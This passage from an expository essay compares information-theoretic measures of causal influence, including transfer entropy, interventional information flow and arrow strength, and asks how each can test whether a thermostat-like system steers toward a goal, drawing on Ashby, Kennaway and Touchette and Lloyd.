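Suppose a thermostat brings a room exactly to the temperature set on its dial a minute earlier, while a caretaker sets the dial to the temperature the room had a minute earlier. The room temperature and the dial setting then copy each other. Ay and Polani describe the simplest case, in which two bits start out different, with either equally likely to be the 1, and swap values at every step. Both bits alternate between 0 and 1 forever, so each bit's past is enough to predict it, as in Schreiber's repeating ring. Transfer entropy is therefore 0 in both directions, even though each bit completely determines the other's next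 value.

Suppose two bits start with opposite values and copy each other at every step. A second pair starts the same way, but its bits have no further contact and each inverts itself at every step. The two pairs produce identical records, so no measure computed from records alone can distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by resetting one bit, because the other bit would take on the new value at the next step in the copying pair but would keep alternating as before in the inverting pair. The information flow from one bit to the other is 1 bit for copying and 0 bits for inverting.

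The flow is 1 bit if the experimenter holds only the target's present value fixed, or holds nothing fixed. Ay and Polani write the flow with the target's whole past held fixed, to match transfer entropy. But the source's present value is a copy of the target's previous value, so fixing that past also fixes the source and leaves nothing to vary. The flow would then be 0 once the record was more than one step long.

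Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, call the example somewhat unfair, because no amount of observation could reveal the influence. They therefore let each copy go wrong with probability ε. The transfer entropy becomes H(2ε(1−ε)) − H(ε), where H(p) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p. The causal influence is 1 − H(ε), which is the mutual information between the source and the target's next value, since nothing else links those two. Evaluating both formulas gives:

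| Copying error | Transfer entropy | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.143 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 10% | 0.211 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 1% | 0.060 bits | 0.919 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.009 bits | 0.989 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the error rates of the thermostat and the caretaker both fall from 10% to 0.1%, the dial's influence on the room nearly doubles, but the transfer entropy falls by more than 95%.

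Transfer entropy can also miss influence that runs only one way. Ay's later paper *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* gives an example in which one series drives both itself and a second series. Transfer entropy to the second series is zero both when there is no coupling and when the coupling is perfect. The same effect occurs in a heating system when a timer switches the thermostat between a day setting and a night setting every twelve hours. The room's temperature soon follows a daily pattern, and an analyst with a long enough record can predict the temperature from that pattern. Knowing the setting then adds almost nothing to the prediction, although the setting controls the heat.

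Janzing and colleagues show the fault in a case with only two arrows, Y_{t−2} → X_{t−1} → Y_t, where each variable perfectly copies the one before. Transfer entropy from X to Y is 0, because Y_{t−2} already predicts Y_t. They argue from two postulates that the arrow from X_{t−1} to Y_t should have a strength of 1 bit. The first is that if a causal diagram has only one arrow, the arrow's strength is the mutual information between its two variables. The second, called locality, is that an arrow's strength depends only on how the target responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. Y_{t−2} isn't a direct cause of Y_t, so locality makes it irrelevant, and the first postulate then gives the remaining arrow a strength of 1 bit. Directed information has the same fault because it also conditions on the target's entire past.

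### Joint influence

The lamp with a toggle button, for which Granger causality was 0 and transfer entropy was 1 bit, poses a different problem. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) uses the same rule to criticise transfer entropy. Neither the button's history nor the lamp's helps predict the lamp's next state on its own, but once one is known, the other provides the full bit. The transfer entropy suggests that the button sends the lamp one bit at every step, but an analyst could equally well say that the bit comes from the lamp's own past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the two histories jointly and that it is wrong to assign it to the button, as transfer entropy does.

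In the other example, two independent series of coin flips determine a third by exclusive-or, like the two switches of a staircase light. Transfer entropy from either switch to the light is 0, although moving either switch always changes the light. Complete transfer entropy, which conditions on the other switch, doesn't solve the problem. It is 1 bit from each switch, or 2 bits in total, but the light has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

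James and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is to think of conditioning as subtraction. They divide the information that two sources provide about a target into redundant information, which is available from either source, unique information, which is available from only one, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. A source's mutual information with the target is its unique information plus the redundant information. Conditioning on the other source removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. James and colleagues would prefer to count only unique information as flow, but they note that researchers had not agreed on how to calculate it.

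*A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) expresses transfer entropy as the mutual information between the source's past and the target's present, plus an interaction term that is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. For the copying pair, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the target's own past contains everything the source could add. For the lamp, it is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

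Intervention only partly solves this problem. An experiment can show that the button matters, but it can't divide a joint effect between the causes. If an experimenter chooses at random whether to press the button, without knowing whether the lamp is on, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off afterward either way, so the flow is 0. If the experimenter also fixes the lamp's present state, the button determines its next state, and the flow is 1 bit. The same values apply to each switch on the staircase. This example supports James and colleagues' conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure would share the faults of transfer entropy.

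A goal stated as a change can influence an outcome even if it is a poor predictor of that outcome on its own. For example, a request for "two degrees warmer" is little help in predicting the final temperature without knowing the starting temperature. An analyst who compared such requests only with final temperatures could miss most of their influence, even if the heating made every requested change.

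### What to hold fixed and how often to use each setting

To cover cases like the lamp, Ay and Polani define a flow from X to Y while an experimenter holds other variables, Z, fixed:

F(X → Y | do(Z)) = Σ p(z) Σ p(x | do(z)) Σ p(y | do(x), do(z)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x), do(z)) / Σ p(x′ | do(z)) p(y | do(x′), do(z)) ].

The formula doesn't specify which variables belong in Z, and the choice can change the result. In a chain from dial to heater to room, fixing the heater's output makes the flow from dial to room 0. That is the correct result for testing whether the dial warms the room directly. But fixing the heater's output would be a poor way to look for steering, because a system steers through its actions, and fixing them removes the effect.

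Fixing a variable can also create a flow. Ay and Polani give an example in which two variables copy the same coin flip and a third is their exclusive-or. The third is always 0, so the coin flip seems to have no effect on it. If an experimenter fixes one of the copies, the third variable then depends on the coin flip, and the flow from the coin flip to it is 1 bit.

The flow can depend on what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. Suppose, following an example of Ay and Polani's, that a heater receives its setting over a main wire and a backup wire that always carry the same signal. One design follows the main wire regardless of the backup. Another follows the main wire if the two agree and acts at random if they differ. Because the wires always agree, the two designs produce identical records. But if an experimenter fixes the backup and varies the main wire, the flow is 1 bit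 for the first design and ¾ log₂(4/3) = 0.311 bits for the second.

A measure of influence can include or exclude information that the source only passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with three trains. Train B is late because it waited for train A, and train C is late because it waited for B. With nothing held fixed, the flow from B to C includes the delay that B inherited from A. Holding A's delay fixed leaves only what B added. Similarly, a dial that passes on a tenant's wishes has a large flow to the room's temperature, but the flow is zero if the tenant's wishes are held fixed. Both measurements are legitimate, the first for testing whether the dial works and the second for finding where the goal came from.

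Janzing and colleagues also show that the seemingly sensible rule of always fixing the source's direct causes leads to sudden jumps in the information flow. Suppose one switch on the staircase very slightly influences the other. The experimenter then fixes the influencing switch, and the flow from the other switch to the light is almost exactly 1 bit. If the influence disappears, the experimenter no longer fixes anything, and the flow drops to 0.

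The formula also requires a distribution for the source, p(x). In Schamberg and colleagues' lottery example, winning has a huge effect on a person's spending, but so few people win that the lottery and spending share almost no information. The servo's score also depends on p(x). It falls from 0.531 to 0.211 bits if the goal signal is 1 in only 10% of steps, though the servo works as well as before.

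One way around this is to use the channel capacity, the highest mutual information any input distribution can achieve. For the servo, it is 0.531 bits no matter how rarely anyone turns the dial. Janzing and colleagues describe capacity as a measure of potential influence and mutual information as a measure of factual influence. They prefer factual influence because capacity can depend on rare settings whose effects are hard to estimate. For testing whether a device responds to its goal, though, potential influence seems closer to what people want to know, since a thermostat doesn't become less responsive when its owner rarely touches it.

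### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues reject Ay and Polani's flow as a measure of the strength of a single arrow. A version of the staircase light shows why. Switch Z is set by a fair coin flip, switch X copies Z with a 10% error rate, and the light Y is X⊕Z. If the experimenter fixes nothing, the flow from X to Y is 0, even though X affects the light. If the experimenter fixes Z, the flow is 0.469 bits, because X then varies only through its copying errors.

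Now suppose Z copies X instead, again with 10% errors. The joint distribution of the switches and the wiring of the light are the same as before. But fixing Z no longer restricts X, so the flow from X to Y is 1 bit. This violates locality, since the arrow from X to Y hasn't changed.

Their alternative is to treat the arrow as a wire and measure what happens if someone cuts it. The loose end at Y still needs an input, so they feed it random values with the same distribution as X but no connection to it. The joint distribution after the cut is

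P_cut(x, y, z) = P(x, z) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′),

and the strength of the arrow is D(P ‖ P_cut), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original distribution from the new one. In the staircase example, the strength is 1 bit regardless of which switch copies the other and how accurately.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to want it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The arrow's strength is how much the pattern of infection would then differ from the current one.

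The measure also satisfies their remaining postulates:

- Removing arrows of zero strength must leave a diagram that can still account for the observed dependencies.
- An arrow must be at least as strong as the conditional mutual information between its two ends, given the target's other causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so must every arrow in it.

For a target with two causes, the strength splits into

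I(X;Y|Z) + D( P(Y|Z) ‖ P_cut(Y|Z) ).

The second term is zero if the two causes are independent. If they are closely correlated, the conditional mutual information is too small, and the second term makes up the difference.

The table below gives the values for the examples so far, with the goal signal as the source. The state's other input is its own present value for the lamp and the other switch for the staircase light.

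| System | Transfer entropy | Flow, nothing fixed | Flow, other inputs fixed | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause pair | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits (no arrow) |
| Copying pair | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Inverting pair | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits (no arrow) |
| Lamp with toggle button | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Staircase light, one switch | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

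Arrow strength gives the most sensible answers in this table, but it can be 0 for each of several arrows that matter together. Suppose a goal signal travels to a controller over three wires, and the controller follows the majority. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority, so each wire has a strength of 0 even though cutting all three destroys 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues give this as a reason to consider sets of arrows as well as single ones.

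Schamberg and colleagues raise a more serious objection, using a well-known example about contraceptive pills. The pill may raise the risk of blood clots directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself carries a risk of clots. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk, but the combined strength of the arrows would still be positive, because under the postulates a set of arrows has positive strength if any arrow in it does. Arrow strength is therefore a poor measure of the total effect. Schamberg and colleagues also object that neither arrow strength nor Ay and Polani's flow corresponds to a clear causal question, such as how much the risk would change if a particular woman stopped taking the pill. Janzing and colleagues accept that different purposes may require different measures.

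Ay has since questioned whether a measure based on perturbing a system can describe the system when nobody perturbs it. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* proposes a measure that uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventions, but merges source values that have the same effect on the target. In the common-cause pair, the goal signal has no effect on the state, so its two values merge into one and the flow is 0. The measure satisfies the postulates of Janzing and colleagues.

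As Ay acknowledges, however, the flow is discontinuous. If the state copied the goal signal instead of the coin once in a million steps, the two values would no longer merge, and the flow would jump from 0 to 1 bit. The method also requires knowing the mechanism, which is often what an experimenter is trying to discover.

### A defence of transfer entropy

In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Joseph Lizier and Mikhail Prokopenko argue that much of this criticism faults transfer entropy for failing to measure causal effect, which it shouldn't be used to measure. They distinguish predictive transfer, which is how much knowing the source helps someone predict the target's next state, from causal effect, which is how much changing the source would alter that state. They recommend transfer entropy for measuring predictive transfer and Ay and Polani's information flow for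 measuring causal effect.

They compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and all update at once. Under the rule they chose, rule 54, a cell changes state if at least one of its two neighbours is on and otherwise stays the same. Most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. Researchers often describe gliders as carrying information from one part of the row to another.

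Lizier and Prokopenko ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps and measured the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour. With 16 steps of the target's history, they found:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 0.080 bits |
| Complete transfer entropy | 0.193 bits |
| Information flow | 0.523 bits |

The rule explains the size of the flow. If a cell's right-hand neighbour is on, the cell changes regardless of its left-hand neighbour. If the right-hand neighbour is off, the left-hand neighbour determines whether the cell changes. Each cell is off about half the time, so the left-hand neighbour controls about half a bit.

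The two measures differ mostly in the background. There, each cell repeats a cycle of up to four steps, so its own past predicts it almost perfectly and transfer entropy is nearly zero. But the cycle depends on the cell's neighbours, and changing one would disrupt it, so information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is concentrated in the gliders, whose arrival a cell's own past does not predict. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct because transfer entropy measures prediction and information flow measures causal influence.

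They also calculated transfer entropy between cells two places apart, which can't affect each other within one step. It was positive because the more distant cell correlates with the neighbour that does have an effect. They concluded that transfer entropy counts as a transfer of information only if the source is known to be a cause. Complete transfer entropy and information flow were both zero for these cells. However, the automaton never produced some of the combinations of states needed to calculate the flow from observations, so they had to use their knowledge of the rule.

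They also found that people who can't intervene can sometimes estimate the flow from observations alone. When they shortened the target's history from 16 steps to 1, complete transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost equal to the flow. They list three conditions for this agreement. The history must include only past states that directly affect the next one, every combination of causes must occur in the record, and an analyst must learn as much about the source by fixing the other causes as by observing them. Rule 54 nearly meets the last condition, since the source shares only 0.01 bits with the other causes.

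An analyst usually can't check these conditions without already knowing most of the causal structure. If short circuits start fires only near inflammable material, and the record contains no short circuit near such material, complete transfer entropy won't detect that short circuits can cause fires.

The distinction between prediction and cause is a good defence of transfer entropy, but it limits what the measure can contribute to a test for steering. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend establishing the causes first, then using transfer entropy to study how the system processes information, yet a test for steering has to find out, among other things, whether the goal signal is a cause of the state. A low transfer entropy doesn't rule out a causal influence, since a thermostat on a regular timer would resemble the automaton's background.

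### Goals set at random

An experimenter who can choose the goal can avoid most of these complications. Suppose a coin toss decides the goal signal at each step, and the coin can affect the state only through the goal signal. The state then has no influence on the goal, and no common cause links them. It makes no difference whether the experimenter sets the goal signal to 1 deliberately or waits for the coin to do so, which means that

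P(S | do(G=g)) = P(S | G=g).

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues use the same property of randomised variables to give their own measure a causal meaning. Substituting the equation into Ay and Polani's formula removes every "do" and leaves I(G;S). So when G is randomised, the causal flow equals mutual information, which didn't distinguish a button from a bell in the earlier example. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the system's causal structure or recording every other cause.

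To test for causal influence, the experimenter has to override the goal signal with a separate coin, because randomness from inside the system is not enough. In the common-cause pair, the goal signal is already a fair coin flip, but the same coin also affects the state by another route. With the separate coin, the mutual information between goal and state falls from 1 bit to 0.

Randomising the goal also solves the copying problem. If a coin flip sets the dial, instead of a caretaker copying the thermometer onto it, the room's past no longer predicts its next temperature. Mutual information, transfer entropy and flow from dial to room are then all 1 bit. In the dial system, the goal signal normally copies the state. The imposed settings have no effect on the state, so all three measures drop to 0.

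If someone presses the lamp's button at random, a single press shares 0 bits with the lamp's next state, and the flow with nothing fixed is also 0, so both measures miss the joint influence. Comparing whole histories reveals it, because every press coincides with a change in the lamp. A record of ten steps gives 9 bits of mutual information, leaving only the lamp's starting state unexplained. For the staircase light, the experimenter would also have to record the other switch or hold it still.

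Randomising the goal signal does not distinguish the servo from the display, because both respond to it in the same way. For each, the flow, mutual information and transfer entropy are all 0.531 bits.

More elaborate sequences of goals wouldn't distinguish the two systems, because they also agree over whole histories. Fixing earlier states makes no difference either, because neither rule uses them. The arrow that leaves the goal signal also has the same strength in both systems when measured by cutting it. That strength is 0.531 bits if the causal diagram contains only the goal signal and the state, and 1 bit if the diagram also includes the disturbance and, for the servo, its estimate and action.

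The dial on a thermostat and the dial on a screen can have the same causal influence, measured in bits, on the things they control. To tell the thermostat from the screen, the experimenter has to record or change the disturbance as well as the goal.

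## Constant goals and cancelled disturbances

Disturbances also matter because many goals rarely change. Directed information, transfer entropy and mutual information all depend on the state varying with the goal, so they are zero when the goal is constant, however well the system steers. Cancelling disturbances also removes evidence of steering, because if the state never moves, observing it alone doesn't reveal that the system is holding it still.

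### Goals that rarely change

The fixed-goal servo's goal signal has zero entropy, so the mutual information, the transfer entropy and every term in Massey's sum are 0. Interventional information flow is also 0 if the experimenter imposes each goal as often as it normally occurs, because the experimenter then imposes the same goal every time. The strength of the arrow from goal to state is 0 too, because cutting the arrow would feed in the same constant as before.

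A goal that changes only occasionally causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the goal signal flips between 0 and 1 at random in 5% of steps, and the state copies it perfectly one step later. Over a long record the two values are equally common, so the goal shares 1 bit with the next state. But the state stays the same in 95% of steps, so its own past leaves only 0.286 bits of uncertainty about its next value. The goal signal removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 0.286 bits per step.

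| Steps in which the goal flips | Mutual information at a lag of one step | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5% | 1 bit | 0.286 bits |
| 1% | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| 0.1% | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |

The device is the same in every row. Directed information per step falls in the same way over a long record, and so does the mutual information between whole histories, because the state does not influence the goal here.

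Dividing by the number of changes doesn't produce a stable figure either. The transfer entropy is 5.7 bits per change at a flip rate of 5% and 11.4 bits at 0.1%, because rarer changes are more surprising. Both ways of counting mostly reflect how often somebody turns the dial.

### Imposing other goals

One remedy is to try goals that the system doesn't normally receive. An experimenter can turn the dial on a thermostat whose owners never touch it, or calculate from a model what would happen if someone did. If a fair coin sets the goal of the fixed-goal servo, the information flow from goal to state rises from 0 to 0.531 bits, the same as for the ordinary servo.

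The result depends on how far apart the chosen goals are and how often each one occurs. A thermostat that keeps a room within a degree of its setting would score 1 bit in a trial that used 15°C and 25°C equally often, but close to 0 in a trial that used 19.9°C and 20.1°C. With ten well-separated settings, the score could reach log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that every information quantity involving a goal is relative to a prior, a probability distribution over the possible goals. In their model, the prior belongs to the observer trying to infer the goal. It can represent that observer's ignorance, or the frequencies of different goals in many past interactions.

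This is tolerable if the experimenter states the prior and uses the same one for every system in a comparison, but "0.531 bits of goal influence" still describes a system together with a set of trials.

Some systems have no goal signal G that an experimenter can readily vary. In many car engines, a pellet of wax expands as the coolant warms and opens a valve to the radiator. The melting point of the wax sets the temperature at which the engine settles. No signal carries this goal, so changing it would mean replacing the wax, which changes the mechanism itself. Living things pose the same difficulty, since a mammal's target body temperature is somewhere inside the animal and may be hard to find. An experimenter can still vary the disturbances, for example by driving the car up a steep hill.

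### A controller that hides its own causes

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple feedback controller to see what its variables would reveal to an observer. In the notation used here, the state is the sum of the controller's action and a disturbance, S = A + D. The action changes at a rate proportional to the error, which is the gap between the goal signal and the state:

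dA/dt = k(G − S).

With k = 100, the controller settles in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance drifts randomly over about a second, so the controller has plenty of time to respond. Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds in one-millisecond steps, first with the goal fixed at 0 and then with the goal drifting like the disturbance but independently of it.

| Correlation between | Constant goal | Varying goal |
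|---|---|---|
| Action and disturbance | −0.999 | −0.718 |
| Action and state | 0.002 | 0.718 |
| State and disturbance | 0.043 | −0.031 |
| Goal and state | undefined | 0.998 |
| Goal and action | undefined | 0.717 |

Correlations below about 0.05 in these runs are indistinguishable from zero. This threshold is high for a million data points because the signals drift slowly. Each value is close to the one before, so unrelated signals often correlate by chance.

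With a constant goal, the disturbance affects the state and the state affects the action, but neither link produces a correlation. The strongest correlation is between the disturbance and the action, which are connected only through the state.

This follows from the equations. The controller keeps the state close to 0, with fluctuations about one twenty-third as large as the disturbance's. Since A = S − D, the action must be almost exactly −D. The state is proportional to the action's rate of change, and over a long record a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change. This is because the product of the action and its rate of change, added up over the whole record, equals half the difference between the squares of the action's last and first values. That difference stays bounded as the record grows, so the average product tends to zero.

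When the goal varies, the state follows it, so the two have a correlation of 0.998. The action is then close to G − D. Because G and D vary independently and by the same amount, the action's correlation with each should have a magnitude of 1/√2, or 0.707, and the simulation came close to this. The action and the state now correlate only because both follow the goal. The action's correlation with the error is −0.002, although only the error drives the action.

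Many methods for inferring causes from observations assume faithfulness, roughly that variables with a causal link will be correlated. A controller cancels effects systematically, not by the coincidence that defenders of faithfulness say exceptions require, so neither more data nor a modest change in its parameters will restore the missing correlations.

Kennaway acknowledges, however, that correlation is not the same as mutual information. He gives the example of a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage. If the voltage follows a sine wave, the correlation between the two is zero, but a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, and mutual information would detect the connection. Similarly, when the controller's goal is constant, the state's history in principle holds complete information about the disturbance, even though the correlation between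 them is near zero. An analyst with a perfect record of the state could add up the tiny errors to reconstruct the action, then subtract the action from the state to recover the disturbance.

Recovering it requires frequent and very precise measurements. Kennaway shows that if a capacitor's voltage varies at random and the samples are further apart than the time over which the voltage stays correlated with itself, the mutual information between voltage and current also disappears. Kennaway tested imprecise measurements too. The action and the full disturbance add up to exactly the state, but when a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unrecorded, the correlation between the state and the sum of the action and the recorded disturbance fell from 1 to 0.132. The correlation fell this far because the unrecorded tenth was much larger than the fluctuations the controller had let through.

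The pattern also depends on how fast the controller responds. In another set of runs, Kennaway made the disturbance and the goal vary ten times faster than the controller could settle. The action then did not correlate with any other variable, including the goal.

### Turning the disturbance into a coin flip

A well-controlled state shows little trace of the disturbance, so an experimenter can test for control by checking for that trace. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described such a test in 1956, in a passage that *Cybernetics Regulation in Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019) reproduces. A buyer choosing between two water-baths exposes each to similar heating and cooling for a day. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no information about the disturbances.

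The servo and the display gave identical results when the disturbance flipped the state in 10% of steps, but this test separates them. If the experimenter makes D a fair coin flip, the servo's next state is still G⊕E, where E is 1 in the 10% of steps when the servo misestimates the disturbance. The goal still shares 0.531 bits with that state. The display's next state is G⊕D, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the goal is, so the shared information drops to 0.

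| Steps in which D = 1 | Servo, goal to state | Display, goal to state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 25% | 0.531 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 50% | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| 100% | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |

These figures hold for mutual information, transfer entropy and directed information per step if the goal is a fair coin flip. Without disturbances, the display outscores the servo because there is nothing to correct and the servo's estimates can be wrong. The last row shows that a disturbance has to be unpredictable as well as strong to lower the display's score. If D flips the display every time, the state is always the opposite of the goal, which is as informative as a match.

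An experimenter who can record the disturbance doesn't need to change how often it occurs, and can instead calculate I(D;S|G), the information the disturbance gives about the next state once the goal is known. For the servo, this is 0 bits at any rate of disturbance, because E is independent of D. For the display, it equals the entropy of the disturbance, which is 0.469 bits at the original rate of 10% and 1 bit at a rate of 50%.

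If the goal is a fair coin flip and the analyst leaves it out, the disturbance test can't distinguish the display from the servo. Both states share 0 bits with the disturbance, in the display's case because the random goal hides the disturbance's effect. A constant goal avoids this problem. The fixed-goal servo scored 0 on every measure of influence from goal to state, but the disturbance test works on it without changing the goal. The servo's state shares 0 bits with the disturbance, while the state of a display with a fixed goal would share 1 bit with a fair-coin disturbance.

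For a feedback controller like Kennaway's, the test needs a stated measurement resolution. The controller senses only the state, so each disturbance must leave some trace there before the controller can respond. Ashby's buyer would find no information in a record made with an ordinary thermometer, but might find plenty in one made with a perfect thermometer.

A system that steers well under normal conditions can also fail the test. As Kennaway points out, the disturbance must be of a size and speed that the controller can handle. For example, a home thermostat can keep a room warm with a window open, but not with a wall missing.

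### Correction and insulation

A state can also stay constant because disturbances do not affect it. Kennaway's example is a nail, which may hold an object in place against many forces but is not a control system. Control systems use a source of energy to keep a variable at its reference value.

A single-bit version is a sealed display, whose casing keeps the disturbance D out entirely. An internal fault, unrelated to D, flips the display's state in 10% of steps, so next S = G⊕(fault). The sealed display passes both versions of the disturbance test with the same scores as the servo. The experimenter can tell it from the servo only by looking at the action, which for both displays is the signal sent to the screen and always equals G.

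The servo's action is G⊕D⊕E. Given the goal, this action carries 0.531 bits of information about a fair-coin disturbance D, because it reveals the servo's estimate of D, which is right 90% of the time. The sealed display's action carries 0 bits. The servo's state carries no information about the disturbance, even though its action does.

It also helps to check that the disturbance could have affected the state. Plenty of things have no effect on a thermostat's room, such as the weather on another continent, and resisting them is no achievement. If the experimenter fixes the action, the servo can no longer compensate, and the disturbance determines its state completely. The sealed display's state still doesn't respond. With both the goal and the disturbance as fair coin flips, the values are:

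| | Servo | Display | Sealed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and state | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Disturbance and state, given the goal | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disturbance and state, with the action fixed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disturbance and action, given the goal | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal and action | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row could mislead anyone who looks only at a system's actions. The goal carries 0 bits about the servo's action alone, because the action depends on the disturbance to be cancelled and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either goal. The display's internal signal, by contrast, is a perfect copy of the goal, even though the display does no steering. The goal's influence on the servo is visible only when the disturbance is also known, in which case the goal carries 0.531 bits about the action. Similarly, in a house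 with a good thermostat, the heater's running time over a winter may reflect the weather far more than the setting.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* presents Ashby's general rule for how much an action has to vary. If V is the variety of a set of values, measured in bits, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions) − K,

where K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. A regulator that responds identically to two different disturbances will get two different outcomes, so blocking every disturbance requires at least as many responses as there are disturbances to block. The sealed display relies entirely on K, while the servo has no buffering and must vary its action.

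Kennaway would object to the servo's design. He criticises the common idea that control systems work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to offset them, because such a system cannot oppose a disturbance it fails to sense. In his view, control requires sensing the controlled variable itself. The servo works without doing so because each step starts afresh, so a wrong estimate affects only one state. If errors accumulated, as they would for a ship that steered by estimates of the wind without ever checking its position, the servo would drift away from its goal.

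Kennaway also describes a practical form of the disturbance test, which Powers called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change a variable. If the variable barely moves, the experimenter looks for something else that changes to oppose the disturbance, which may be the system's action. For example, a candle beside a thermostat barely warms it but makes the rest of the room cooler, because the furnace runs less. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might think the furnace was detecting the candle directly.

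Raginsky's definition of directed information requires imposing the state, and the candle also illustrates a problem with this. In a room with a working thermostat, an experimenter can set the temperature only by overpowering the heating, which pushes the system outside its normal operation. An attempt that doesn't overpower the heating just adds another disturbance.

### What a controller has to know

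A servo can't cancel a disturbance that it has no information about. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd turned this observation into a theorem, first in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) and then with a fuller proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004). Let X be the state before the controller acts, C the controller's choice and X′ the state afterwards. Then

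H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes from the state. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any open-loop controller, one whose choice doesn't depend on the state, could remove. I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the state. Each bit of it therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their simplest example is a controller that can leave a bit alone or flip it. If the bit is a fair coin flip and the controller can't see it, flipping can't reduce its entropy, so ΔH_open is 0. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. It gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy.

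The proof starts with the cases in which the controller makes one particular choice, c. In these cases it behaves like an open-loop controller that always chooses c, acting on the starting states that led to that choice. It therefore can't remove more entropy than ΔH_open, so H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ ΔH_open. Averaging over the choices gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open. Since H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), it follows that H(X|C) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open. Adding I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) to both sides gives the theorem.

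The step from the particular choice to ΔH_open works only if ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting distributions, including ones that never occur. *Proof Explained* shows why with a game in which a player guesses a five-bit string picked by a computer. The output is 00000 if the guess is right and a random choice from the other 31 strings if it is wrong. Suppose the computer picks between two strings with equal probability. A player who can see the string gathers 1 bit and always gets 00000, removing 1 bit of entropy. A player who can't see it does best by always guessing one of the two, but the wrong guesses raise the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. If ΔH_open were −2.48 bits, the theorem would wrongly imply that the player who sees the string must add at least 1.48 bits of entropy. The correct maximum is 0, which a blind player achieves when the computer always picks the same string.

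The theorem also helps explain why the servo and the display were hard to tell apart. With the goal held at 0, X is the disturbance, C is the servo's action and X′ is its error. When the disturbance is a fair coin flip, the servo gathers 0.531 bits and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469, the largest reduction the theorem allows. When the disturbance occurs in 10% of steps, the servo gathers 0.211 bits, but the entropy is 0.469 bits both before and after. The servo's own errors also occur in 10% of steps, so doing nothing would have worked equally well.

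Touchette and Lloyd also prove a result that matches Kennaway's missing correlations. If every available action changes the entropy by the same amount, a controller makes the best use of its information exactly when its choice shares 0 bits with the final state. The servo meets this condition when the disturbance is a fair coin and the goal is fixed, because its action then gives no information about whether its estimate was wrong. An analyst who measured the information between action and outcome would therefore find 0 bits even though the controller was making the best use of its information.

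A thermostat acts repeatedly, and most of what it learns from one reading it already knew from the one before. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that only new information reduces entropy further. The total reduction due to information over n actions is

Σ I(X_t; C_t | C_1, …, C_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, n.

This closely resembles Massey's sum. If each action depends only on the current state and the earlier actions, it is the directed information from the state to the action. Directed information can therefore measure something essential to steering, though the earlier tests applied it in a different place. Here it measures the information the controller gets about the world, and a constant goal doesn't make it zero.

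The theorem has limits as evidence about a system. The environment alone may cause a large drop in entropy, as when water runs to the bottom of a basin, and ΔH_open accounts for this. The theorem's lower bound on the system's information can also be far below the true amount. In an easier version of the guessing game, where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, a player who sees four of the five bits reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind player can reduce it by up to 1 bit. The theorem therefore implies that the player who sees four bits has at least 1.17 bits of information, although the true figure is 4.

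### Forgetting where it started

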